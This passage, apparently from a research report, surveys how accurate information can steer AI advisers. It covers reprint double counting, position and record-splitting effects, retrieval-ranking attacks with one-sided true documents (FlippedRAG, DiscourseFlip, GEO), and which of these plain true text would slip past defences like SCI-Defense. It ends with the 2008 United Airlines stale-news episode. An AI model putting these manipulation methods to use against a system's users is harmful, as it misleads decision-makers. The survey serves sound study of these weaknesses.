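Suppose a newspaper is right 65 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a reader starts at even odds. When the paper answers yes, the odds become 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86 to 1, which is a 65 per cent probability of yes. If nine other papers reprint the article, the reader still has only one source, so the estimate should stay at 65 per cent. A reader who treats the ten articles as independent multiplies the odds by 1.86 ten times, reaches about 488 to 1, and becomes 99.8 per cent sure.

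Many reports are neither pure copies nor fully independent. Ten reporters at the same briefing share its errors, but each may also notice something the others missed. If the errors of any two reports have a correlation of r, then k reports together are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

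The formula applies to measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out exact values for yes-or-no reports, which are a little lower than the formula's at intermediate correlations. The table applies their values to three "yes" reports from one source, each 65 per cent reliable, for a reader who starts at even odds.

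| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1 | 65% |

They then showed language models six such reports from two sources. The prompt stated the starting probability, how the reports arose and how strongly they depended on one another, so each of the 2,976 cases had one right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of it in all but 3 of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical reports from one source the weight of 2.9 independent ones, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. The two accurate models reasoned at a low setting before answering, while the other two had reasoning switched off, so the difference in accuracy may be due as much to the reasoning setting as to the model.

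Strong current models can therefore do this arithmetic when someone tells them how the reports depend on one another. A news feed rarely does.

### How much of the news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for shared text and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the archive, so many matching articles were missing from it. The search also could not detect reworded copies.

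Most of the copying was routine. Of 150 matched pairs the researchers labelled, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from titles with the same owner, and 22 were syndicated. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages, but removing the boilerplate left the overall share at 18.9 per cent. A typical group of copies included two outlets, though 165 groups included 11 to 50.

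An opponent that gets one true story onto a news agency's wire may therefore not need to copy it. News outlets could produce the sixty documents about a single convoy in the ordinary course of their work.

### Three reprints instead of one report

The same study tested how reprints affect a model's judgement. Its main test used 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. A model saw a claim with no report, one report or several reports from invented outlets, and answered true or false. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1 per cent of the claims. The table gives the percentage that each model accepted in five of the other conditions.

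| Model | One report | Three reprints | Ten reprints | Three reprints, all from one outlet | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6 | 71 | 44 | 0 | 34 |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21 | 90 | 50 | 62 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 61 | 100 |

Three reprints changed Llama's answer to "true" on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4's on 55, and changed none the other way. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to "true" on 22 claims and away from it on 12, so its smaller rise could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash already answered "true" on almost every claim after a single report, so repetition could add little.

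The models responded to different features of the copies. Copies under different outlet names persuaded Llama, but three reprints from one outlet did not persuade it of any claim. Phi4 responded to both the repetition and the names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, but identical text hardly affected it. Different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, because any newsroom can rewrite an agency story in minutes.

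More reprints did not always help, as Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten than after three. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran out of space. Prompt length does not explain the rest, because phi4 accepted claims 93 per cent of the time when three reprints were mixed with seven unrelated reports.

The effect also persisted when the models could answer "unsure" instead of having to choose yes or no. phi4 accepted 33 per cent of the claims after one report and 96 per cent after three reprints, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11 to 59 per cent.

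The results for false claims are also evidence about manipulation that uses only true information. The researchers tested claims that were true in their invented world as well, and the models accepted true and false ones at nearly the same rates in every condition. The models had no way to know where an invented person was born, so they relied on the reports. Three reprints should therefore raise belief in a true report about as much as in a false one.

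Repeating a true report does a different kind of harm, though. The barges are in the north, so a commander who becomes surer of that is not misled unless the added confidence carries over to the conclusion that a landing will follow there, or the repeated report crowds out the southern clues. Metales and colleagues measured belief in the repeated claim itself, so their results support the idea that repetition strengthens that belief but provide little evidence about the size of these further effects.

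Background knowledge gave the models some protection. When a claim contradicted a fact that they probably knew, three reprints persuaded phi4 only 24 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 per cent. An opponent's upcoming plans are not in any training data, so a military AI adviser is closer to the models judging invented people.

### When repetition outweighs a better source

Repetition can also make a model abandon a source that it would otherwise prefer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named an invented source. Without repetition, 11 of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both named individuals and social media accounts.

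The researchers then showed the social media table twice and the government table once, and all 13 models switched to the social media answer. The average shift was 34 points when the second copy came from a different account and 30 points when it came from the same account. When a single table named both accounts in its heading, the shift was only 6 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from repeating the text, and little from the number of sources.

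These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to pick an answer without reasoning first. One of the two tables also had to be wrong, whereas in the two-port case the northern and southern reports are all correct but point in different directions. A model might handle that kind of disagreement better. Still, the result suggests that ranking by source quality may not keep many true but minor posts from outweighing an official notice.

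### When models discount repetition

In other experiments, models largely ignored exact copies of a message. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on arithmetic problems that each model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A message, apparently from a calculator or a user, proposed an answer, and a second message sometimes followed. The models mostly discounted the second message if it repeated the first exactly. A distinct message that agreed with the first moved them further, but less than it would have on its own. The shortfall was 39 to 71 per cent of the first message's effect, depending on the model. Later messages influenced the models more than earlier ones.

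If the two messages came from independent sources, an ideal reader would add their effects in full. The discounting that limits the influence of copies therefore also makes these models give too little weight to real confirmation.

In line with Magruder's principle, the models were easier to persuade of answers they already thought likely. But on these problems at least, once a message arrived, they gave their prior opinions only 20 to 65 per cent of the proper weight, measured in log odds. At 40 per cent, a model that had favoured one answer over another by four to one would behave as though it had favoured it by about 1.7 to one.

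*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether it matters to a model where agreement comes from. In its 500 invented scenarios, two sources disagreed about something like the location of an object, and the text explained who had observed it and who had only passed on a report. Qwen3.5-27B responded roughly as a careful analyst would. Repeating a report changed the share of choices for one side by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed it by about 6. When the second speaker relayed a separate observation instead, the share changed by a further 59 points.

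These results fit with the others if models discount copies mainly when the text makes the common origin clear. An exact repeat in a short prompt is easy to recognise, and the invented scenarios described each report's path. The reprints appeared under different outlet names and didn't mention their origin. That is closer to an ordinary feed, where only some of twenty papers running an agency story will credit the agency. This doesn't explain why Schuster's models were also swayed when the same account appeared twice. Having to answer without reasoning may have mattered, but no experiment here tested that factor alone.

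### Order

Reversing the order of two documents adds no information, so if the answer changes, it is wrong in at least one order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used this to test four models as judges. Each model was given pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, with every pair shown in both orders, and had to choose a winner. The summaries of each article were nearly equal in length.

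The judges contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times on between 24 and 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. A judge choosing at random would do so on half the pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the summary next to the article had the advantage. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's contradictory verdicts favoured the first position by 52 to 1 when the article came before the summaries, and the second by almost 4 to 1 when it came last.

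The best position in the context depends on how a developer has laid out the prompt, which an outsider may have no way of knowing. This makes position difficult for an opponent to use, as well as difficult for a defender. The summaries were also nearly equal in quality, and position probably matters most when the options are otherwise similar.

Order can also affect which items a model ranks highest. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained models to rank 25 films, books or fashion products for a particular user. They then chose an item the user had shown no interest in, gave the model the same 25 items in 50 random orders, and kept the order most favourable to that item. In models from one family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reordering alone moved 10 to 14 per cent of films and 43 to 57 per cent of books into the top five from outside it.

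Those figures are close to an upper limit, because the simulated attacker controlled the whole list, saw every ranking and could try again 49 times. An opponent that posts reports about barges can do none of this directly. The difference between films and books is more worrying. The researchers suggest that position matters more when the descriptions give the model less information, and evidence about an opponent's intentions is usually thin.

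*What Counts as Evidence?* uses invented scenarios to compare a wider range of models. Zhang and colleagues varied three things separately: which report came first in the text, which event happened later, and which of two conflicting sources had the better record (right seven times out of eight, versus four out of eight for the other). The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices. Opposite signs in the text-order column mean that one model favored the report placed first and another favored the report placed last.

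| Model | Text order | Event time | Source's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | 52.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | −28.1 | 69.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 39.4 | 17.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | 68.2 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | 25.3 | 33.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.0 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Even the large effects can change a lot with the surrounding text. In a separate run of the two oldest Qwen models in the table, adding irrelevant text of a certain length cut the effect of order from 42 points to 16 in one model and from 27 to 12 in the other. It is therefore hard for an opponent to rely on this weakness or for a defender to measure it definitively.

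### Emphasis

An opponent can give a true report more prominence by splitting it up, without repeating it or changing its position. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small open-weight models the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by between 10 and 33 points. Splitting still raised the probability in every comparison when the researchers also fixed the number of slots, the headings and the total length.

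Merging passages from four separate sources into one record had the opposite effect, reducing their influence by 9 to 32 points. A staff officer who combined the bridging tender, the berth closure and the hospital notice in one digest entry might therefore unintentionally weaken the case for the south. Retrieval systems commonly split long documents before storing them, so a developer unaware of any dispute can still shift the balance between two sides.

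Judges also favoured longer summaries. In comparisons where a judge chose a winner, the longer summary won 74 per cent of the time before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, and 57 per cent afterwards. Some of the original advantage may not have been bias, since the longer summaries could have contained more information.

Restating a fact can make a model use it. Qwen3.5-27B identified the source with the better record 99 per cent of the time, yet exchanging the two records moved its choices by only 1 point. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts from the text in plain prose near the question, the exchange moved its choices by 26 points. For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect rose from 5 points to 14. The restatement probably improved the models' reasoning here, but the experimenters restated the facts about both sources, whereas an opponent would restate only the facts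 that helped it.

The source named on a report has less predictable effects. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. In the reprint experiment, however, putting the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News on three identical reports did not raise acceptance for any model. Acceptance fell from 90 to 55 per cent for phi4 and from 76 to 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because rival agencies don't normally publish identical text.

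### Anchoring and framing

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move towards a recently mentioned number. It suits truth-only manipulation because the number can be accurate. An opponent could publicise its navy's total of 400 landing craft shortly before an adviser estimates how many are in the northern port.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked three older models for judgements on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without a biasing element such as an irrelevant high number. The average shift was 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. Starting from even odds, a report with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 would also shift a reader's judgement by 7.7 points, so the effect is small next to that of three reprints. The averages pool anchoring with other biases, such as base-rate neglect and the sunk-cost fallacy, and shifts in opposite directions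 would cancel out. Anchoring alone could therefore have a stronger or weaker effect than these averages.

There is even less evidence on framing. A clean test would describe the same event as "barges assembled" to one group of models and "barges massed" to another, have people confirm that neither wording adds a fact, and compare the answers. The reprint experiment varied the wording but not the slant. The Liverpool experiments changed slant, selection and order all at once. Shao and colleagues compared exact copies with paraphrases, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol treated the two almost identically. But the prompt told the models that the reports shared an origin, and the paraphrases were deliberately neutral.

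### Stronger models and military questions

Sensitivity to the order of the text has fallen the most. The effect shrank from 44 points to 28 and then to 8 across three successive versions of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model, and it was close to zero in Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-6 Sol. Size alone does not seem to explain the decline, because the largest models in the ranking experiment were not consistently harder to manipulate than the smallest. But those models had at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems.

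The strongest models handle stated dependence between reports well, but less exactly when the description is vague. When Shao and colleagues gave the level of dependence in numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. When the level was described in words instead, both models still gave less weight to more dependent reports, but they matched the exact answer in only 319 and 435 cases, respectively. This is unsurprising, because the prompt no longer contained the figures needed to calculate it.

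GPT-6 Sol also responded inconsistently to whether two agreeing speakers relied on the same observation or separate ones. In one set of scenarios, this difference changed its choices by 42 points. In another set, which also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence, it changed them by less than 1 point. One possible reason is that the model based its choices on the sources' records.

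The model's sensitivity to track records and dates is reasonable, because when two sources conflict, the one that has been right more often is the better choice, and when a situation changes, the later event usually matters more. But an opponent can exploit both tendencies using true information. Garbo did this by building up his record, and the opponent in the missile-battery model did it by timing its updates. A model that ignores the order of its documents may therefore still be vulnerable to an opponent who controls when each report appears and seems to have a good record.

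It is less clear whether reprints still persuade the best models when nobody points out that they share a source. The newest model in the reprint experiment was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and the study of source preference used open-weight models of similar age. Telling a model to count each source only once, filtering out copies and averaging its answers over several orders of the evidence may all reduce these errors. A model's behaviour without these remedies shows how much error they need to correct.

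These experiments used birthplaces, summaries of science news, consumer products, arithmetic and short fictional scenarios, not military reports. Most of the questions had a settled answer, unlike a question about a coming landing. A military adviser may also have to combine satellite images, intercepts and news of very uneven quality. Position and repetition could matter more in that setting because the evidence is weaker, or they could matter less because an adviser with several kinds of source has more ways to detect that forty reports describe the same convoy.

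## Experiments that change what a retrieval system ranks first

The experiments on repetition and order gave the model its documents directly. In a working adviser, a retrieval system first selects the documents the model receives, so an opponent who raises the rank of one true document can keep another from reaching the model without deleting it.

Suppose the commander's store holds ten relevant documents. Five (N1 to N5) point to a landing in the north and five (S1 to S5) to one in the south, but the model has room for only four. Retrieval ranks them alternately: N1, S1, N2, S2 and so on. Each northern document doubles the odds of a northern landing, and each southern one halves them. A reader who starts at 50 per cent and reads all ten will stay there.

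| Documents the opponent moves to the top | What the model reads | Probability of a northern landing |
|---|---|---|
| None | N1, S1, N2, S2 | 50% |
| N5 | N5, N1, S1, N2 | 80% |
| N5 and N4 | N4, N5, N1, S1 | 80% |
| N5, N4 and N3 | N3, N4, N5, N1 | 94% |

Promoting N5 pushes S2 down to fifth place, and the model reads only the top four documents. Promoting N4 as well pushes out N2, so the balance stays the same, but a third promotion pushes the last southern document out of the top four. An auditor who checked the store would still find five true documents on each side.

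### Which attacks use only true content

Only some of the ways researchers have changed rankings meet the no-falsehood condition. Publishing many accurate documents on one side meets it, as does publishing them in a form that software reads easily. Rewriting a real document to include more figures and quotations meets it if they are genuine, and so does padding a real document for the ranking system if the padding contains no false claim or instruction. Many of the best-known attacks plant invented documents, so they are useful here only for comparison.

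Some of the experiments don't fit neatly into these groups. In several, a language model wrote the documents, and the evidence that it kept to the facts is weak.

### Adding accurate documents on one side

The cleanest test of true content comes from Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. For each topic, they added two to seven documents, all arguing for the same side, to a store of more than 50,000. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents prepared for the experiment and, after settling their disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims that the cited sources supported.

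The store already held roughly thirty documents on each topic from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates. Claude Opus 4.8 used the five top-ranked documents to answer each question. Another model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's debate material | Average score, added documents in favour | Average score, added documents against | Gap |
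|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |

The gap is the most useful column because any opinion the model already held affects both directions and largely cancels out. A gap of 0.698 would result if 35 in every 100 answers switched from opposing to supporting. With seven added documents, the gap for four models from other companies ranged from 0.41 for Gemma-4-31B to 0.81 for Llama-4-Maverick.

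If retrieval had picked documents in proportion to their numbers, the seven added documents would have filled about one of the five places. Either they filled more places than that, which is plausible for documents prepared for these topics, or a single document changed the answer a lot. Yang and colleagues also kept the altered store but gave Claude two documents from each side and one neutral one. The scores then moved from +0.373 to +0.153 and from −0.325 to +0.038, so most of the effect came from which documents reached the model.

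An opponent can write documents that rank well without seeing the document store. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) had a language model write one-sided passages on 452 open questions and added them to 4,662 Wikipedia pages. Between 88 and 90 per cent of the passages matched their question more closely than the Wikipedia pages did. Wu and Saxena cite earlier findings that retrieval systems tend to favour text written by language models, which would give such passages an advantage whatever their content.

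They describe the planted passages as factually correct, but the evidence for this is weak. An automatic fact-checker reached no verdict on about 70 per cent of the sentences. Among the rest, it supported 73 to 79 per cent in the planted passages and only 63 per cent in the ordinary ones, which came from Wikipedia pages. A checker that rejects more than a third of the Wikipedia sentences it can check is too unreliable to show that the planted passages are true.

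### Adding machine-targeted text to real documents

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the original documents but added a short string of words to the start of three to ten of them. They used 30 ProCon topics and a store of about 500,000 documents. The model read the three top-ranked documents.

The assumed attacker knows what users will ask, can edit a few documents and can query the system without limit, but cannot see the software or the whole store. It uses the replies to build an imitation of the retrieval system, then uses the imitation to find words that raise a document's rank. The researchers also tested a weaker attacker that used a standard ranking model instead of querying the target. The table shows results averaged over the two directions, with Llama-3 writing the answers.

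| Retrieval model | Rise in the promoted side's share of the top three | Answers manipulated, attacker queries the system | Answers manipulated, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 37 points | 53% | 42% |
| ANCE | 36 points | 45% | 37% |
| Co-Condenser | 22 points | 38% | 22% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14 points | 35% | 23% |

A rise of 37 points means that about one of the three documents changed sides. Asking the same question twice with an unaltered store gave a different opinion in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, so some answers would have changed anyway. With only 30 topics, the differences between neighbouring rows are not reliable, but the newest retrieval model, Qwen3, seems harder to manipulate than Contriever.

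Planting invented documents did not work much better than adding text to real ones. With Contriever, it succeeded on 57 per cent of topics in one direction and 67 per cent in the other. For real documents with added text, Chen and colleagues report 53 per cent in one direction. In the other, one of their tables gives 53 per cent and another gives 63 per cent.

The invented documents were also much easier to detect, because each one contained the user's question. At a setting that wrongly flagged 7 per cent of clean documents, a spam detector caught 98 per cent of the invented documents but only 25 per cent of the real ones with added text.

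The manipulation also affected people who read the answers. Average support for assisted dying, on a seven-point scale, was 4.7 in a control group and 2.7 among those who used the manipulated system.

### Ten documents and hundreds of questions

An opponent may not know what a staff officer will ask. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore targeted networks of related questions. The experiments used 40 topics, with an average of 146 questions each, and a store of about 680,000 passages from web searches. The attacker could add only ten documents per topic and never queried the target system. An AI agent drafted each document, tested it on stand-in models and revised it to cover more questions.

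With one retrieval model, BGE, at least one planted document reached the top five for 39 to 44 per cent of questions, and 27 to 33 per cent of answers moved in the intended direction. With the stronger Qwen-Embedding, planted documents reached the top five for 13 to 16 per cent of questions, and 12 to 14 per cent of answers moved. Some of this movement is noise, because an older attack whose documents reached the top five for only about 1 per cent of questions also appeared to move 4 to 6 per cent of answers.

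Retrieving more documents did not reliably fix the problem. When the number of retrieved documents rose from one to nine, the share of questions with a planted document among them rose from 17 to 42 per cent. The answers shifted most at seven documents and only slightly less at nine.

Gong and colleagues also ran a study with 81 students, using Joe Biden and LeBron James as topics. About half of those who used the manipulated system changed their opinion in the intended direction. A separate group was asked to look for manipulation, and only 22 per cent identified the target on one topic and 7 per cent on the other.

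The researchers describe the planted documents as grounded in fact, but the agent revised them to improve persuasion and coverage rather than accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many questions ten documents can reach than of what true documents can do.

### Generative engine optimisation

Website owners have commercial reasons to seek the same influence. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means changing a page so that AI search tools use or cite it more. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2024, found that adding citations, quotations or statistics to a page could raise its visibility by up to about 40 per cent, according to *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Visibility means how much of the answer comes from the page, so a page that supplied 10 per cent of an answer might then supply 14 per cent.

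That finding is probably weak evidence about rank. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that GEO studies have typically put the optimised page straight into the model's context, so the page did not have to be retrieved first.

Yu and colleagues tested nine GEO methods on a ranking task and found small effects. For each of 480 shopping queries, a language model ranked ten products before and after one product's description was rewritten. That product reached the top three for 7.1 per cent of queries before the rewriting and 7 to 9 per cent afterwards. Some of the rewrites included invented quotations and statistics, so this was not a test of true content. Still, if invented quotations hardly change a ranking, there is little reason to expect genuine ones to do much more.

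In the same study, repeated attempts with feedback were far more effective. An attacker revised its text up to five times, checking the ranking after each attempt. Across shopping and web queries, this raised how often the target ranked in the top three from 17 per cent to 47 per cent with added arguments and to 67 per cent with added reviews. However, the reviews described tests nobody had carried out. An opponent outside a military network would also lack feedback on the rankings.

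Li and colleagues required their rewrites to keep to the facts of the original page. For each query, one page out of ten was a GEO rewrite, and the model read the five that ranked highest. Five current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cited the rewritten page in 50.3 per cent of answers on average. The researchers call this the attack success rate, but it overstates what the rewriting achieved. An average page would reach the top five half the time, and the rewritten page did so in 345 of 616 tests, or 56 per cent. There is no citation rate for the same pages before rewriting, so the gain is unknown.

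Changes to a page's structure may matter more. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search tools did not cite 43 per cent of relevant pages. They compared 949 pairs of cited and uncited pages to find out why. In 66 per cent of pairs, the uncited page lacked something the question required. In 24 per cent the problem was technical; for instance, the software could not load the page or separate its text from menus and advertising. Repairing each page's fault raised citation rates by 15 to 40 per cent while changing only about 5 per cent of the content. At that rate, a page previously cited for 50 questions in 100 would be cited for 58 to 70.

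Technical faults like these could affect the two-port case without anyone making a false statement. If the southern port publishes its bridging tender as a poor scan, the adviser's software may never extract the text. The opponent can also make sure that every bulletin about the northern barges is a clean, well-labelled page.

Li and colleagues cite measurements of deployed AI search engines in which the retrieval stage filtered out traditional search-engine spam but not manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer. This filtering is useful because spam can also influence language models. In Yu and colleagues' ranking task, which had no such filter, adding text stuffed with search terms improved a product's rank in 37 per cent of 120 queries. But an accurate newspaper article about barges contains no spam, so this filtering would not remove it.

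### Would plain true text get past the new defences?

Yu and colleagues' system, SCI-Defense, uses a language model to score each document on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a narrative that leads the reader to a verdict. Two simpler tests check for unnatural strings of text and exaggerated relevance. The system moves any document it flags to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

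The defense works well against argumentative text, blocking 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. But the share of documents it flags falls steeply as the text becomes plainer.

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Added reviews, revised to win the ranking | 96.2% |
| Added arguments, revised to win the ranking | 89.6% |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 69.8% |
| Rewrite with added sources | 12.7% |
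| Rewrite with added statistics | 2.7% |
| Rewrite in a more confident tone | 2.1% |
| Rewrite for style only | 1.3 to 2.1% |
| Unaltered text | 1.2% |

By design, SCI-Defense does not check whether a claim is true. A plain report that forty barges left harbour contains none of the five devices, so it would almost certainly pass. An honest intelligence assessment might fail, because a good assessment cites authorities, weighs alternatives and leads the reader to a conclusion.

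The headline figures may overstate how well SCI-Defense would work for this purpose, even against persuasive text. On web pages rather than products, it caught only 50 per cent of the added arguments and 77 per cent of the added reviews. The experiment also relied almost entirely on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, as attacker, ranker and judge. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system.

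Li and colleagues' system, GEO Defender, uses pairs of pages to train a ranking model to rank the original page above its GEO rewrite. Another model draws on earlier successes and failures to write guidance for the answering model on which sources to trust. With both parts in place, the average share of answers that cited the rewritten page fell from 50.3 to 6.2 per cent. The models used the other pages about as much as before.

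GEO Defender needed only 36 training examples, drawn from three GEO methods, and it also worked against four methods absent from its training. This suggests that it detects something common to optimised text. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that good, honest pages also typically contain statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing, and that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. GEO Defender has no information about intent. It detects traces of rewriting, which an honest author using the same techniques may also leave.

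A local newspaper's report on the northern barges is an original page. In GEO Defender's training pairs, the original is always the document that should rank higher. If an opponent only stages the event and lets journalists write about it, nothing in this training would lead the defence to demote the report, and it might rank the report above an optimised page about the south.

### From the public web to a closed military store

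None of these experiments used a military document store. If the store is closed, an outsider cannot query the adviser, see the rankings or edit documents. An attack is weaker without queries but can still work. Chen and colleagues' attacker manipulated 22 to 42 per cent of answers without querying the target, and the attackers in the experiments by Wu and Saxena and by Gong and colleagues never queried it.

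Controlling what enters the store is therefore the stronger protection. Operators keep most of that control when the collection is purely internal, as with the Russian headquarters tools, but lose much of it when the store automatically collects news and social media.

A large store does not offer much protection. The stores in the opinion experiments ranged from a few thousand documents to about 680,000 passages. An added document competes only with those close to the question, so an opponent's press releases about a port may not reach the top ten if the commander's own reconnaissance has produced twenty detailed reports on it, but a handful may fill the list if almost nobody else has written about the port.

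These experiments ranked documents by similarity to the question or by a language model's judgement, while a military system might also consider the date, source and classification. Putting restricted reports first would limit an opponent's influence through the press. But in the two-port case, the southern clues (the tender, the berth notice and the hospital's announcement) are all public, so the same rule would rank them lower, along with the barge stories.

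Most of the experiments that measured stance also used questions of opinion, which have no correct answer to constrain the model. Wu and Saxena found that narrower questions left less room for bias. In two collections with such questions, 20 to 37 per cent of their passages ranked well but failed to lean the intended way. The answer to how many berths a port has should be harder to manipulate than the answer to whether a government should raise taxes. The question of where an opponent will land is probably in between, because it has a right answer but no document in the store contains it.

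Yang and colleagues' result is the most likely to carry over, because they used recent models and checked a large sample of the added documents for accuracy. Their attack also requires little of an opponent, who only has to get a few true documents supporting one side into the store and have the ranking system treat them like any others.

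## What has been observed outside the laboratory

The published accounts of Maven, Svod and Lavender described earlier contain no confirmed case of an opponent steering a military AI adviser with true information alone. In June 2025, accurate reports of American bombers flying west misled people, but the public accounts of that operation do not mention an AI adviser on the Iranian side.

The lack of a publicly confirmed case is weak evidence that no one has steered an opponent's AI advisers with selected true information. A sender who succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and use the method again, and the victim might never find out. If a successful operation had a 5 per cent chance of being publicly confirmed by now, the lack of a confirmed case would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95. That would lower a 50 per cent belief that such an operation had occurred to 49 per cent.

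The evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. Some of the clearest comes from stock markets, where minute-by-minute prices show how strongly readers reacted to a report.

### An old bankruptcy with a new date

On 10 December 2002 the Chicago Tribune published an accurate report that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. The article stayed in an online database shared by several newspapers that Tribune Company owned. According to the company's press release, *Tribune Says Confusion Over 2002 Article Started with Google Search Agent* (2008), one person opened the article at 1 a.m. on Sunday 7 September 2008. The company believes this single visit put the article in a box of most-viewed stories, because so few people were reading the business pages of the Sun-Sentinel, its Florida newspaper, at that hour.

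Cohen (2008), Google's product manager, described the next steps in a blog post, *Update on United Airlines story*. Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, found no link to the article at 1:17 but found one at 1:36 and followed it. The article had no dateline, and the page displayed that day's date above it, so Google News indexed the story as new. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

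Tribune Company and Google blamed each other. Tribune Company said the crawler had read the same article at the same address a few days earlier and had apparently treated it as old. Cohen pointed to the date on the page and said Google didn't know why the link had appeared.

The article reached investors on Monday, when an employee of a financial information company searched the internet for recent bankruptcies. The table follows the account in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009).

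| Time on Monday 8 September | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Friday's closing price | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The employee posts a summary to Bloomberg's service for professionals | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
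| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| End of day | | $10.92 |

The price fell as low as 76 per cent below Friday's close. It regained more than half of that loss before the denial appeared, so some traders had probably noticed that something was wrong. The article contained clues, including a share price of 97 cents for a company then trading at around $12.

The effect outlasted the correction. Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the wider stock market, an airline index and the oil price to estimate what United's shares would have been worth without the mistake. The shares took until the seventh day to return to that level. Shares in four other large airlines fell by between 26 and 32 per cent at worst and closed between 2.5 and 5.3 per cent down, although the article was not about them. The researchers tested several explanations for the slow recovery, including that month's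 banking crisis, but the data supported none of them.

This episode comes close to isolating the effect of timing, because the text had been public for almost six years and only its apparent date changed. The article was accurate but the date Google News gave it was wrong, so this isn't a pure case of misleading with the truth. Carvalho and colleagues call the episode false news rather than stale news because there was no new bankruptcy.

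The same mistake is possible in a military document store. If the software records when it collected a report but not when the reported event happened, it can store and rank a two-year-old account of barges leaving harbour as if they had left this morning.

### A front page with old findings

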